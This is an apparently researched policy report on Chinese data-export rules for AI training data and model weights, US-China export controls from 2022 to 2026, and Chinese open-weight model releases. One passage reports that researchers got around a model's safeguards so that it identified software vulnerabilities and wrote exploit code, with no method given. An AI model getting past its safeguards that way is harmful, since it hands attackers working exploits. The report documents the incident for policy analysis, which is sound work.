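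### The free-trade-zone lists

Article 6 of the provisions lets each free-trade zone draw up a "negative list" of the data that still needs one of the three routes. Companies in the zone can export all other data without using any of the routes. Han Kun reported that Beijing published its first list in August 2024, covering AI training data, cars, medicine, retail and civil aviation. In May 2026 the city extended the system to its whole territory and from five fields to nine. Xinhua reported in August that the system had already produced the country's first case in the AI field. Shanghai made its own list city-wide in April 2026, according to the People's Daily article *让数据跨境流动又快又好* (2026).

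The Beijing municipal government's *数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025版）* relaxed the thresholds for AI developers. Sending training text abroad requires an assessment only if the text includes sensitive information about at least 100,000 people, ten times the national threshold. For 10,000 to 100,000 people, a contract or certificate is enough. For audio and images, the assessment threshold is 50,000 people. Video is not on the list, so the national thresholds presumably still apply to it.

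The company must register before using the list. Under the city's filing guide, *数据出境管理清单（负面清单）申报指南（2026版）*, district officials check the application within ten working days and pass it to the city's internet office, which reviews it with other departments.

### How many applications succeed

By March 2025, two and a half years after the system began, the national regulator had completed 298 security assessments, according to MLex's *China completes 298 data-export security assessments by March, regulator says* (2025). Of these, 44 involved important data, and seven of those 44 (15.9%) failed. The 44 applications covered 509 items of important data, and the regulator approved 325 of those items (63.9%) for export.

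The applications averaged about 12 items each, so the seven that failed would account for roughly 80 of the 184 refused items. Unless the failed applications were unusually large, officials also refused items in applications they otherwise passed. An applicant with important data therefore had a good chance of exporting something, though often less than it asked for. The figures cover only completed assessments, so they do not show how many companies filed, withdrew, or decided not to apply.

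### Chat logs for a model trained in Singapore

A Chinese developer that wanted to train a model in Singapore on the chat logs of 1.2 million Chinese users would need a security assessment because the logs cover more than 1 million people. This would be true even if the logs contained nothing sensitive, the developer did not operate critical infrastructure, and no ministry or region had declared such logs to be important data. Sending 600,000 users' logs in December and the rest in January would keep the annual count below 1 million in both years, but officials could treat that as splitting the transfer to avoid an assessment.

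For a developer with 80,000 users, the rule depends on what people told the chatbot. If none of the logs contains sensitive information, the developer needs none of the three routes. If the logs contain sensitive information about some users, it needs a contract or certificate for fewer than 10,000 of them and an assessment for 10,000 or more. That threshold is one user in eight, and people often ask chatbots about their health or money. The developer would have to search the logs for sensitive material to know which rule applied, or remove that material before sending the logs abroad.

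If the logs contain important data, the developer needs an assessment no matter how few users there are. Engineers at a power company, for example, might have pasted unpublished details of its control systems into the chat.

A developer registered in Beijing could use the city's list instead:

| Chat logs | National rules | Beijing list, for training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million users, 150,000 with sensitive information | Assessment | Assessment |
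| 1.2 million users, 50,000 with sensitive information | Assessment | Contract or certificate |
| 80,000 users, 30,000 with sensitive information | Assessment | Contract or certificate |
| 80,000 users, 5,000 with sensitive information | Contract or certificate | None |
| 80,000 users, none with sensitive information | None | None |
| Any number, with important data | Assessment | Assessment |

The second row is based on a literal reading of the list. For model training, the list gives thresholds only for sensitive information, and it applies the usual limit of 1 million people to "other" uses of the data. Officials might not accept that a company can send a million people's ordinary chats abroad under a contract, or with no procedure at all if fewer than 10,000 users revealed anything sensitive.

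### Do the weights carry the data?

The developer could also train the model in China and send only the finished weights to Singapore. The logs would stay on Chinese servers, and the thresholds above would not obviously apply, since they depend on how many people's information a company sends abroad. But the weights may contain some of the information in the logs.

If the 1.2 million users had 50 conversations each, at 500 tokens a conversation, the logs would come to 30 billion tokens, or about 120 gigabytes of text. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Although the model file sent abroad would be larger than the logs kept in China, most individual conversations would leave only a faint statistical trace in the weights. But a model may reproduce a passage word for word, especially one that appeared many times in training. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini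 and colleagues recovered hundreds of such passages from OpenAI's GPT-2 by prompting it, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

Legal writers disagree about whether data protection law should apply to models as well as datasets. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models as Personal Data* argues that it should, because all large language models memorise some of their training data. ICLE's *LLMs Are Not Databases* argues that memorisation is rare relative to the amount of training text, and is concentrated in predictable and heavily repeated passages. On that view, rules for stored records fit models badly.

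Neither work is about Chinese export rules, but their disagreement matters for those rules. If a model counted as the personal information of everyone in its training data, the developer would need an assessment to send the weights to Singapore, and anyone who published weights would be exporting those people's data to the whole world. The Personal Information Protection Law suggests a narrower test. It excludes anonymised information, defined as information that cannot identify a particular person and that nobody can restore. A model that gives out a user's home address would fail. If nobody could extract such details from a model, its developer would have a good case that it passes, though nobody can try every prompt to confirm this.

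Chinese writers have mostly described the problem without settling it. In *大语言模型数据隐私保护的难点与探索* (2024), Shi and Yang of Shanghai's internet office find privacy risks at every stage of a language model's life and focus on how the principles of informed consent and necessary collection can apply to training on so much data. In *生成式人工智能数据跨境流动的法律风险与规制路径* (2026), Song, a legal scholar at the People's Public Security University, considers the rules on generative AI and cross-border data incomplete and recommends a dedicated system.

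Ning, Wu and colleagues instead ask whether a foreign party gains a working capability, built in China from data, algorithms, staff and systems, that it can keep improving. They call this "capability export", which they acknowledge is not a legal term. A company can transfer a capability without sending any data or assigning any patent. Their test would cover the Singapore model even if it had memorised none of its training data, because it depends on what the recipient can do with the model. Their approach is closer to technology licensing than to data protection.

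Beijing's city officials have gone some way towards treating parts of a model as data. The AI section of the city's list gives algorithm source code, test data and "foundation model data" (*jichu moxing shuju*) as examples of important data. The section on self-driving cars adds algorithm parameters, which in a neural network are the weights. Both entries cover only sensitive, high-value data that bears on the industry's competitiveness or, for cars, its safety. The officials' concern is the value of the technology, and they do not mention the people whose data went into it. They also leave "foundation model data" undefined. Chinese developers still publish the weights of large models, so officials evidently do not apply the phrase to every model.

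The officials note under each field in the list that data which is also controlled technology remains subject to the Export Control Law and the Foreign Trade Law. A developer could therefore need both a data assessment from the internet regulator and a technology licence from the commerce authorities for the same file.

The gap is wider for important data than for personal data. A model trained on detailed street images might help someone locate a military site without reproducing any of the images. Beijing's list already covers raw data from which analysts could infer such locations, and the same reasoning could apply to a model that infers them. The October 2026 draft controls address this problem by covering models trained on important or core data.

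### Sharing safety research across the border

Researchers who test AI systems for dangers exchange test questions, records of models' answers, and incident reports. Much of this can leave China freely. Invented questions and logs of a model's answers to them contain no personal information, and the exemption for academic cooperation applies to them unless they contain important data. A Chinese and a Singaporean laboratory could run the same test on their own models and compare the transcripts without filing anything with the internet regulator.

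The most useful material is harder to share. To test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, researchers write questions and model answers that could themselves be dangerous if leaked, which is close to the definition of important data. In Beijing, a test set could also fall under the entry on test data if officials thought it affected the industry's competitiveness. Because the city has published that entry, a laboratory there could not safely rely on the rule that data not announced as important does not count as important data. If a test set is classified as important data, the organisation handling it must also carry out a security risk assessment every year under measures in force since 20 August 2026, according to CMS's *China Releases Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (2026).

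Incident reports often involve a real user. If a chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves, the conversation is sensitive personal information, and sending even one such conversation abroad would normally require a standard contract or a certificate. The emergency exemption would rarely apply, because researchers usually study the case afterwards. They could remove the identifying details, but this would sometimes remove the context that explains the failure. Beijing classifies security incidents and threat intelligence about self-driving cars and their networks as important data, and officials could classify reports about other AI systems in the same way.

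Logs of hacking evaluations face a further restriction because they may describe previously unknown software flaws that the model found. Rules that three Chinese authorities issued in 2021 forbid giving undisclosed vulnerabilities to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier. A Chinese laboratory could therefore share the model's score with an American partner, but would have to withhold the evidence for that score in the log, since it describes the flaws.

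The recipient can matter as much as the content. Under article 36 of the Data Security Law, nobody may give data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval. A government institute that only tests AI models would probably not count as a court or law-enforcement agency. But Ning, Wu and colleagues warn that filing material with any foreign regulator can count as a data export, so a company has to check the material for personal and important data first.

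These rules slow joint research more than they forbid it. Since an approval lasts three years, one assessment could cover regular exchanges of a defined kind of report, and partners would not have to apply for every file. A 45-working-day assessment would be too slow for an urgent warning, which would have to leave out personal and important data or rely on an arrangement already in place. Song recommends that countries recognise each other's standards for cross-border data security, which would spare partners some duplicate checks. For dangerous-capability tests, Chinese researchers would gain more from a published statement of which test sets and logs count as important data, because without one the cautious choice is to keep them in China.

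## 2022 to 2026: American and Chinese controls answer each other

In October 2022, while Chinese regulators were setting up security assessments for data, the United States began restricting the chips that China could buy. The two governments' export controls have affected each other ever since. Some later measures were open retaliation, while for others the government that acted denied any connection, even when the two sides acted within days of each other.

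### Chips and metals, 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls on dual-use items, began requiring a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. It said China was using advanced computing to modernise its armed forces, design weapons of mass destruction and carry out surveillance that violated human rights. A chip needed a licence if it had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a speed of 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, essentially the same chip with the connection slowed to 400 gigabytes a second.

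BIS removed the connection test on 17 October 2023. Performance alone now decided most cases:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. BIS also added a test of performance per square millimetre to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small, dense ones. The H20, which Nvidia designed to fit the new limits, scores about 2,400. The revised rule also applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

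China responded first with a complaint to the World Trade Organization in December 2022. On 3 July 2023 its commerce ministry announced the first Chinese export control in this sequence, requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium from 1 August. Manufacturers use gallium in radar and power electronics, and germanium in infrared lenses and optical fibre. China produced nearly all the world's raw gallium. The ministry cited national security and said the measure targeted no country, but the announcement came three days after the Netherlands, under American pressure, published its own limits on exporting chip-making machines. In October 2023, three days after BIS revised the chip rule, China announced controls on graphite and again denied targeting anyone.

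In December 2024 China stopped denying that its export controls were a response to American ones. On 2 December BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly, and added 140 mostly Chinese organisations to its Entity List of buyers who need a licence. The next day China's commerce ministry banned all dual-use exports to American military users and, in principle, exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. Its spokesperson accused Washington of abusing export controls.

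### A control on model weights that never took effect

In January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three groups with different access to American chips, and for the first time put model weights on the American control list. A developer would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the recipient was a company based in one of 18 close partner countries. That threshold is about 17 times the training compute of the 100-billion-weight model described at the start of this report. Open-weight models were exempt because people abroad can already download them.

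China's commerce ministry condemned the rule and promised necessary measures. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The formal repeal came in November 2026 and also deleted the classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States therefore has no standing export control written for model weights, although it restricted two models by another route in 2026.

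### Magnets and batteries, April to July 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced new tariffs on Chinese goods, China imposed matching tariffs and began requiring licences to export seven rare-earth elements, including dysprosium and terbium, which keep powerful magnets working at high temperatures. It also banned dual-use exports to 16 American organisations and put 11 American companies on its unreliable entity list, which barred them from trading with China or making new investments there. The commerce ministry said the rare-earth licences applied to exports to every country and were meant to support non-proliferation.

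Car factories in several countries ran short of magnets within weeks. In May Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China, accusing Beijing of holding back licences it had promised. After talks in London in June, China resumed approvals and the United States lifted the software restriction. In July Washington told Nvidia that it would license sales of its H20 chip to China, which it had stopped in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked that decision to the agreement on magnets. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip, so the concession Lutnick described was worth less to Beijing than it had first appeared.

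On 15 July the two ministries added technology for making battery cathodes to the restricted section of the export catalogue. The new entry covers technology for making lithium iron phosphate, a related compound containing manganese, and the phosphate material used to make both, above set performance levels. Exporters can still sell finished batteries without a technology licence, but a Chinese company that wants to build a cathode plant abroad or license its process may need one. This mattered to American carmakers because Ford was building a battery plant in Michigan with technology licensed from the Chinese company CATL.

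These entries were probably not a reply to the American measures of that spring, because the ministries had published the draft on 2 January 2025, before Trump took office. The ministry also presented the change as ordinary management of the catalogue.

### The subsidiaries rule and the rare-earth measures

On 29 September 2025, two weeks after American and Chinese negotiators met in Madrid, BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to businesses at least 50% owned by those companies. The rule adds shares together, so a chip designer owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another is subject to the same licence requirements as its owners. BIS wanted to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. The Chinese ministry said the change affected thousands of Chinese companies.

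Ten days later, on 9 October, China announced its widest export controls so far. The ministry added five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium) to the control list. It also controlled some processing equipment and technology, industrial diamonds, lithium batteries and graphite materials. Another announcement extended the controls to foreign-made goods. The ministry said foreign organisations had passed Chinese rare earths to military users, but on 12 October its spokesperson also complained about American measures since the Madrid talks, including the subsidiaries rule.

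Washington had controlled foreign-made goods for years. Under its foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan can need an American licence if the factory used American software or equipment, whatever the value of the American contribution. Under a separate rule, a foreign product generally comes under American control if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% for a few embargoed destinations.

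China adopted both ideas. The first applied to goods on its list that foreign companies made with Chinese technology for mining, refining or recycling rare earths or for making magnets. The second applied to a list of foreign-made materials, chiefly magnets and the targets used to deposit thin films:

Chinese share = value of the listed Chinese rare-earth materials ÷ value of the foreign product

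If Chinese material made up 0.1% or more of a product's value, a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export the product to another country. A Japanese magnet worth $40 would reach that threshold with four cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium, whereas the ordinary American threshold would be $10. Almost any magnet on the list that contained Chinese material would therefore need a licence.

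The ministry intended to refuse applications for foreign military users and for organisations on its control and watch lists, including their subsidiaries owned 50% or more. It copied this ownership test from BIS, which had introduced it ten days earlier. Officials would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips and for research on AI with potential military uses. These rules gave China a way to control the materials used in foreign AI hardware, although it had no similar control over the chips themselves.

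The rules on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December. They would have been hard to enforce, because a magnet maker in Japan, for example, would have had to know where its supplier's dysprosium came from. The ministry required exporters to pass a compliance notice to the next buyer, but a foreign company that ignored the rules would mainly have risked losing its Chinese supplies, which was a serious threat to a company with no other source of dysprosium.

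### The truce of autumn 2025

On 10 October Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November, along with export controls on critical software. Negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur at the end of the month, and Trump and Xi Jinping confirmed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

The United States suspended the subsidiaries rule for one year. It also halved a 20% tariff linked to fentanyl and suspended port fees on Chinese ships. China suspended the October measures for the same period and agreed to buy American soybeans. It suspended its 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States for slightly longer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that Washington was suspending the subsidiaries rule in return for the pause in China's rare-earth controls.

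Bessent's statement is strong evidence that China's controls obtained a concession, because an American negotiator had a strong incentive to describe the deal as an American victory. The matching dates also support his account. Both governments' suspensions began on 10 November 2025 and ran for a year, and both extensions in 2026 ended on the same day.

The American concession was limited, though, because the subsidiaries rule was only six weeks old and the chip rules stayed in place. China, in turn, gave up rules on foreign-made goods that had not yet taken effect. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, in return for 25% of the revenue, but neither government presented that decision as part of the truce. The threat of a 100% tariff also put pressure on Beijing, so the truce does not show what rare earth controls would have achieved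 alone.

The two governments also described the licences differently. The White House said that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American end users, effectively removing controls going back to 2023. But China kept the underlying licensing rules. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a newsletter article, notes that exporters still need case-by-case licences for the seven elements listed in April 2025. China could therefore slow deliveries again without announcing new controls.

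In 2026 China listed Japanese and European organisations over other disputes. It listed the Japanese ones after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan angered Beijing. All the listings used the same legal tool as the April 2025 ban on 16 American organisations, which China kept suspended.

### June 2026: Washington suspends an American model

On 9 June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released two versions of its newest model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, signed by Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

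Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company argued that a narrow flaw did not justify withdrawing a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

Amazon researchers had found the flaw, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the order denied foreign hackers little that they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the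 government did not publish its own evidence.

Officials call this kind of order an "is-informed" letter because it informs one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. According to Just Security, a private letter often precedes a public rule, and the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. This letter differed from earlier ones in covering every foreigner in the world.

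Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. These were the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

The law firm finds both uses unusual. The department treated the model itself as a controlled technology, whereas earlier rules covered weights or source code. It also treated use through an API as an export, although BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. The regulation on military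 intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter covered all countries. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority.

The department lifted the order in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, which let more than 100 American companies and agencies use it (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models, provide staff to help test them, and quickly report serious safeguard failures.

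The order was not a response to any Chinese measure, and it had little direct effect on Chinese developers because Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese-owned companies. It mattered more to customers in allied countries, who learned that Washington could cut off their access to an American model within hours. The American letter also went further than China's October draft, which does not restrict API access.

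Other restrictions were less formal. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another American developer, at the government's request, released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for the government and AI companies to cooperate on releases.

### November 2026: a short extension and a new chip rule

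The suspensions were due to expire in November 2026. Negotiators met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, and on 9 November both governments extended the truce by two months instead of another year. *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026) describes the extension as one of several that China announced while the two sides negotiated a lasting trade deal.

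| Measure | Announced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American subsidiaries rule | September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese controls on five rare earths, foreign-made goods, diamonds, batteries and graphite | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations | April 2025 | Suspended for two months from 10 November |
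| Chinese trade and investment ban on 11 American organisations | April 2025 | Suspended for two months from 10 November |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to American military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
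| American chip controls | October 2022 | In force, and wider since November 2026 |

The date for the subsidiaries rule comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

China has suspended its export controls on 16 American organisations, but Chinese companies still have to apply for permission to sell them dual-use items, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The ministry grants licences to applicants that meet its requirements. It has replaced the ban with case-by-case decisions, which let it reward or delay individual buyers.

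On 16 November, a week after the extension, BIS published a rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. Until then, a Chinese developer that could not import advanced chips could rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires suppliers to get a licence for chips if they know the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers that meet reporting requirements.

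BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million points of total processing performance, counted across linked data centres. That is about 760 H100 chips. If these chips sustained 40% of their peak speed, they would need about seven and a half months to train the 100-billion-weight model and about ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations of the old diffusion rule. Chinese companies could serve many users from a centre of this size, but they could not train a leading model there.

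The US Bureau of Industry and Security made an exception for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social networks, because they "do not pose the same national security threat" (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). ByteDance can therefore keep renting American chips abroad to recommend videos, provided it does not use them to train a large language model. The current version of China's export catalogue, by contrast, restricts recommendation algorithms and has no entry for language models.

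The bureau presented the rule as closing a gap in its own chip controls and mentioned no Chinese measure. China treated the rule as a breach of the truce. Its commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

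Five days later China extended its suspension of the gallium ban. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, called this a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". China thus kept the truce despite a new American control on the technology it most wanted. It may have valued the truce more than a quick reply, or it may have been saving its reply for January, when the main suspensions expire. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until mid-February, about five weeks after that expiry, to obtain licences.

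## 2023 to mid-2026: Chinese developers publish model weights

Chinese companies began publishing the weights of small AI models in 2023, while Washington and Beijing were restricting exports of chips and metals. By mid-2026 several leading developers were publishing the weights of their strongest models, and the commerce ministry had never publicly asked any of them to get an export licence first.

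### From small models to flagships

Zhipu, a Beijing company founded by Tsinghua University researchers in 2019 and now called Z.ai, published ChatGLM-6B in March 2023. The model had six billion weights and ran on a single graphics card. Zhipu at first allowed only research use, then let companies use the model for free if they registered. In August 2023 Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, published Qwen-7B and allowed commercial use from the start. Both companies followed the example of Meta, whose Llama models many developers were already adapting.

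DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company financed by a hedge fund, made open release the norm for large models as well. In January 2025 it published R1, which reasons step by step before answering and performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public model of the time. Rivals that had kept their models closed then began publishing weights. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead, but Baidu published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up whose Kimi chatbot had run on closed models, published Kimi K2 in July.

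| Model (developer) | Published | Weights in billions (active per token) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B (Zhipu) | March 2023 | 6 | Research only, later commercial use after registration |
| Qwen-7B (Alibaba) | August 2023 | 7 | Commercial use, with separate permission above 100 million monthly users |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 (37) | Commercial use, with a list of banned uses |
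| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 (37) | MIT |
| Qwen3, largest version (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 235 (22) | Apache 2.0 |
| MiniMax-M1 (MiniMax) | June 2025 | 456 (46) | Apache 2.0 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 1,000 (32) | MIT, but the largest users must display the model's name |
| GLM-4.5 (Zhipu) | July 2025 | 355 (32) | MIT |
| Qwen3.5, largest version (Alibaba) | February 2026 | 397 (17) | Apache 2.0 |

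The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences are ordinary software licences that let anyone use, change and resell the work with hardly any conditions. Alibaba's 2023 licence forbade developers to use Qwen's output to improve other language models, while DeepSeek explicitly allowed this for R1. The trend towards looser terms may be ending. Alibaba was planning to take a share of the revenue that large commercial users earn from its next open model, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026).

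The larger models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights to process each token but need memory for all of them. DeepSeek trained V3, which uses 37 billion weights per token, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the withdrawn American rule on closed model weights. But at one byte per weight, the model takes up 671 gigabytes, more than eight H100 chips can hold. Few individuals have the hardware to run it, so most users rely on a company that does.

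### What the developers kept back

No developer in the table published all of its training data or all of its code. DeepSeek described its methods in detail, and in February 2025 it published some of the software it uses to spread training over many chips. Within days of R1's release, engineers at Hugging Face, the site where most developers post weights, started a project to rebuild the missing data and code. The Chinese legal article *从代码开源到权重开放* argues that the term "open source" no longer fits such releases of weights, because their legal nature and licence terms depart from the spirit of open source.

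Some companies kept their strongest models closed. Alibaba has done this since at least October 2023, when it offered its largest model only as a service. It published a smaller one a month later. It also withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max, released in January 2025, and Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion weights and was released that September. Zhipu sold its GLM-4 flagship as a closed model in 2024 and published only a small version, but it began publishing its flagships in 2025. ByteDance kept its main Doubao models closed throughout.

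Alibaba made an exception in August 2026, when it said it would publish Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion weights, 95 billion of them active (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*). Its successor, Qwen4-Max, is closed. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts it with earlier Qwen flagships. That contrast is fair for Qwen3.8-Max but not for the two Max models of 2025, which were also closed.

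Even companies that publish the weights of their flagship models have begun to delay them. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the weights for 27 July. In August Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

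### How far the models have spread

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the most detailed count. It tracks about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face and adds usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looks instead at which models researchers name in their papers.

| Measure | Result | Date |
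|---|---|---|
| Total downloads since November 2023 | Chinese models 1.15 billion, American 723 million, European 163 million | March 2026 |
| New models adapted from an existing open model | 70% from Chinese models | February 2026 |
| Text processed by open models on OpenRouter | 72.7% by Chinese models | January 2026 |
| Open-weight models in papers that use a single model family | 60.5% Chinese | August 2026 |

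Downloads of Chinese models overtook downloads of American models in the summer of 2025. Qwen accounts for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, and for almost all adapted models based on Chinese ones. DeepSeek has far fewer downloads overall but leads among models with more than 250 billion weights, with 47% of downloads.

Each measure has weaknesses. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download, including those from automated software tests that repeatedly fetch the same small model. About three-quarters of the downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion weights. But a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers counts only once, and Chinese users often download from other sites. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand data only on the ten most used open models each month, and its customers are mostly developers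 looking for a good price. Lambert and Brand also campaign for more American open models, so they have a reason to stress China's lead, but they describe their method and publish the list of models they track. China does less well on their adjusted measure. Six months after its release, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth most popular model of similar size and age. DeepSeek-V3.2 never matched the tenth most popular model in its size class.

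The figures also obscure weak launches. A month after its release in November 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth of the downloads that R1 had at the same point, according to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models.

Evidence of foreign companies using Chinese models is mostly anecdotal, since companies that run a model privately don't need to disclose it. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a version of its regional language model built on Qwen. The American coding company Cursor acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. Zhang reports that by August 2026 Chinese companies had made eight of the ten most used models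 on OpenRouter, in a ranking that included closed models.

### Why companies publish

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that a closed model gives only a temporary advantage and that a company's real protection is its team. He said that publishing was an honour and attracted talent. He also said his company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money.

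A shortage of chips makes publishing model weights more attractive, because a company without enough computers to serve the world can let other companies run its models. In early February 2025, weeks after R1's release, DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments for its API because its servers were full. By then, Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 from their own data centres. DeepSeek earned nothing from those customers, but it gained users it couldn't have served. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Zhang interviewed, thinks chip restrictions pushed Chinese companies towards cheap, efficient models, and that publishing them builds a community of developers faster than selling API access.

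Open release also helps Chinese chipmakers, who need a model's weights to adapt their hardware to it. When MiniMax published its video model H3 in August 2026, sixteen chipmakers and developer communities announced support the same day, including Huawei's Ascend and Moore Threads as well as AMD and Intel. According to *从代码开源到权重开放*, the purposes of publishing weights include adapting domestic chips faster and offsetting American restrictions on computing power.

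The main benefit of published weights for foreign customers may be that their data doesn't have to go to China. A bank in Frankfurt that won't send client records to a server in Hangzhou can still run a Chinese model on its own servers.

Investors have been willing to back companies that give their main product away. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, yet its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Investors who pay that price are assuming that Z.ai's reputation will turn into income. Alibaba's planned revenue share and its return to a closed flagship model suggest that some companies now want the income sooner.

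### What the state has said

The government's five-year plan of March 2021 was the first to mention open source, and it encouraged companies to publish software code. After R1, official support became much more specific. An action plan of July 2025 promoted open-source platforms and large models, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. In August, the State Council issued opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative, which aims to spread AI through the whole economy by 2035. The opinions call for an open-source community that is open to the world and for projects with international influence. They also encourage universities to count open-source work towards students' credits and teachers' promotion.

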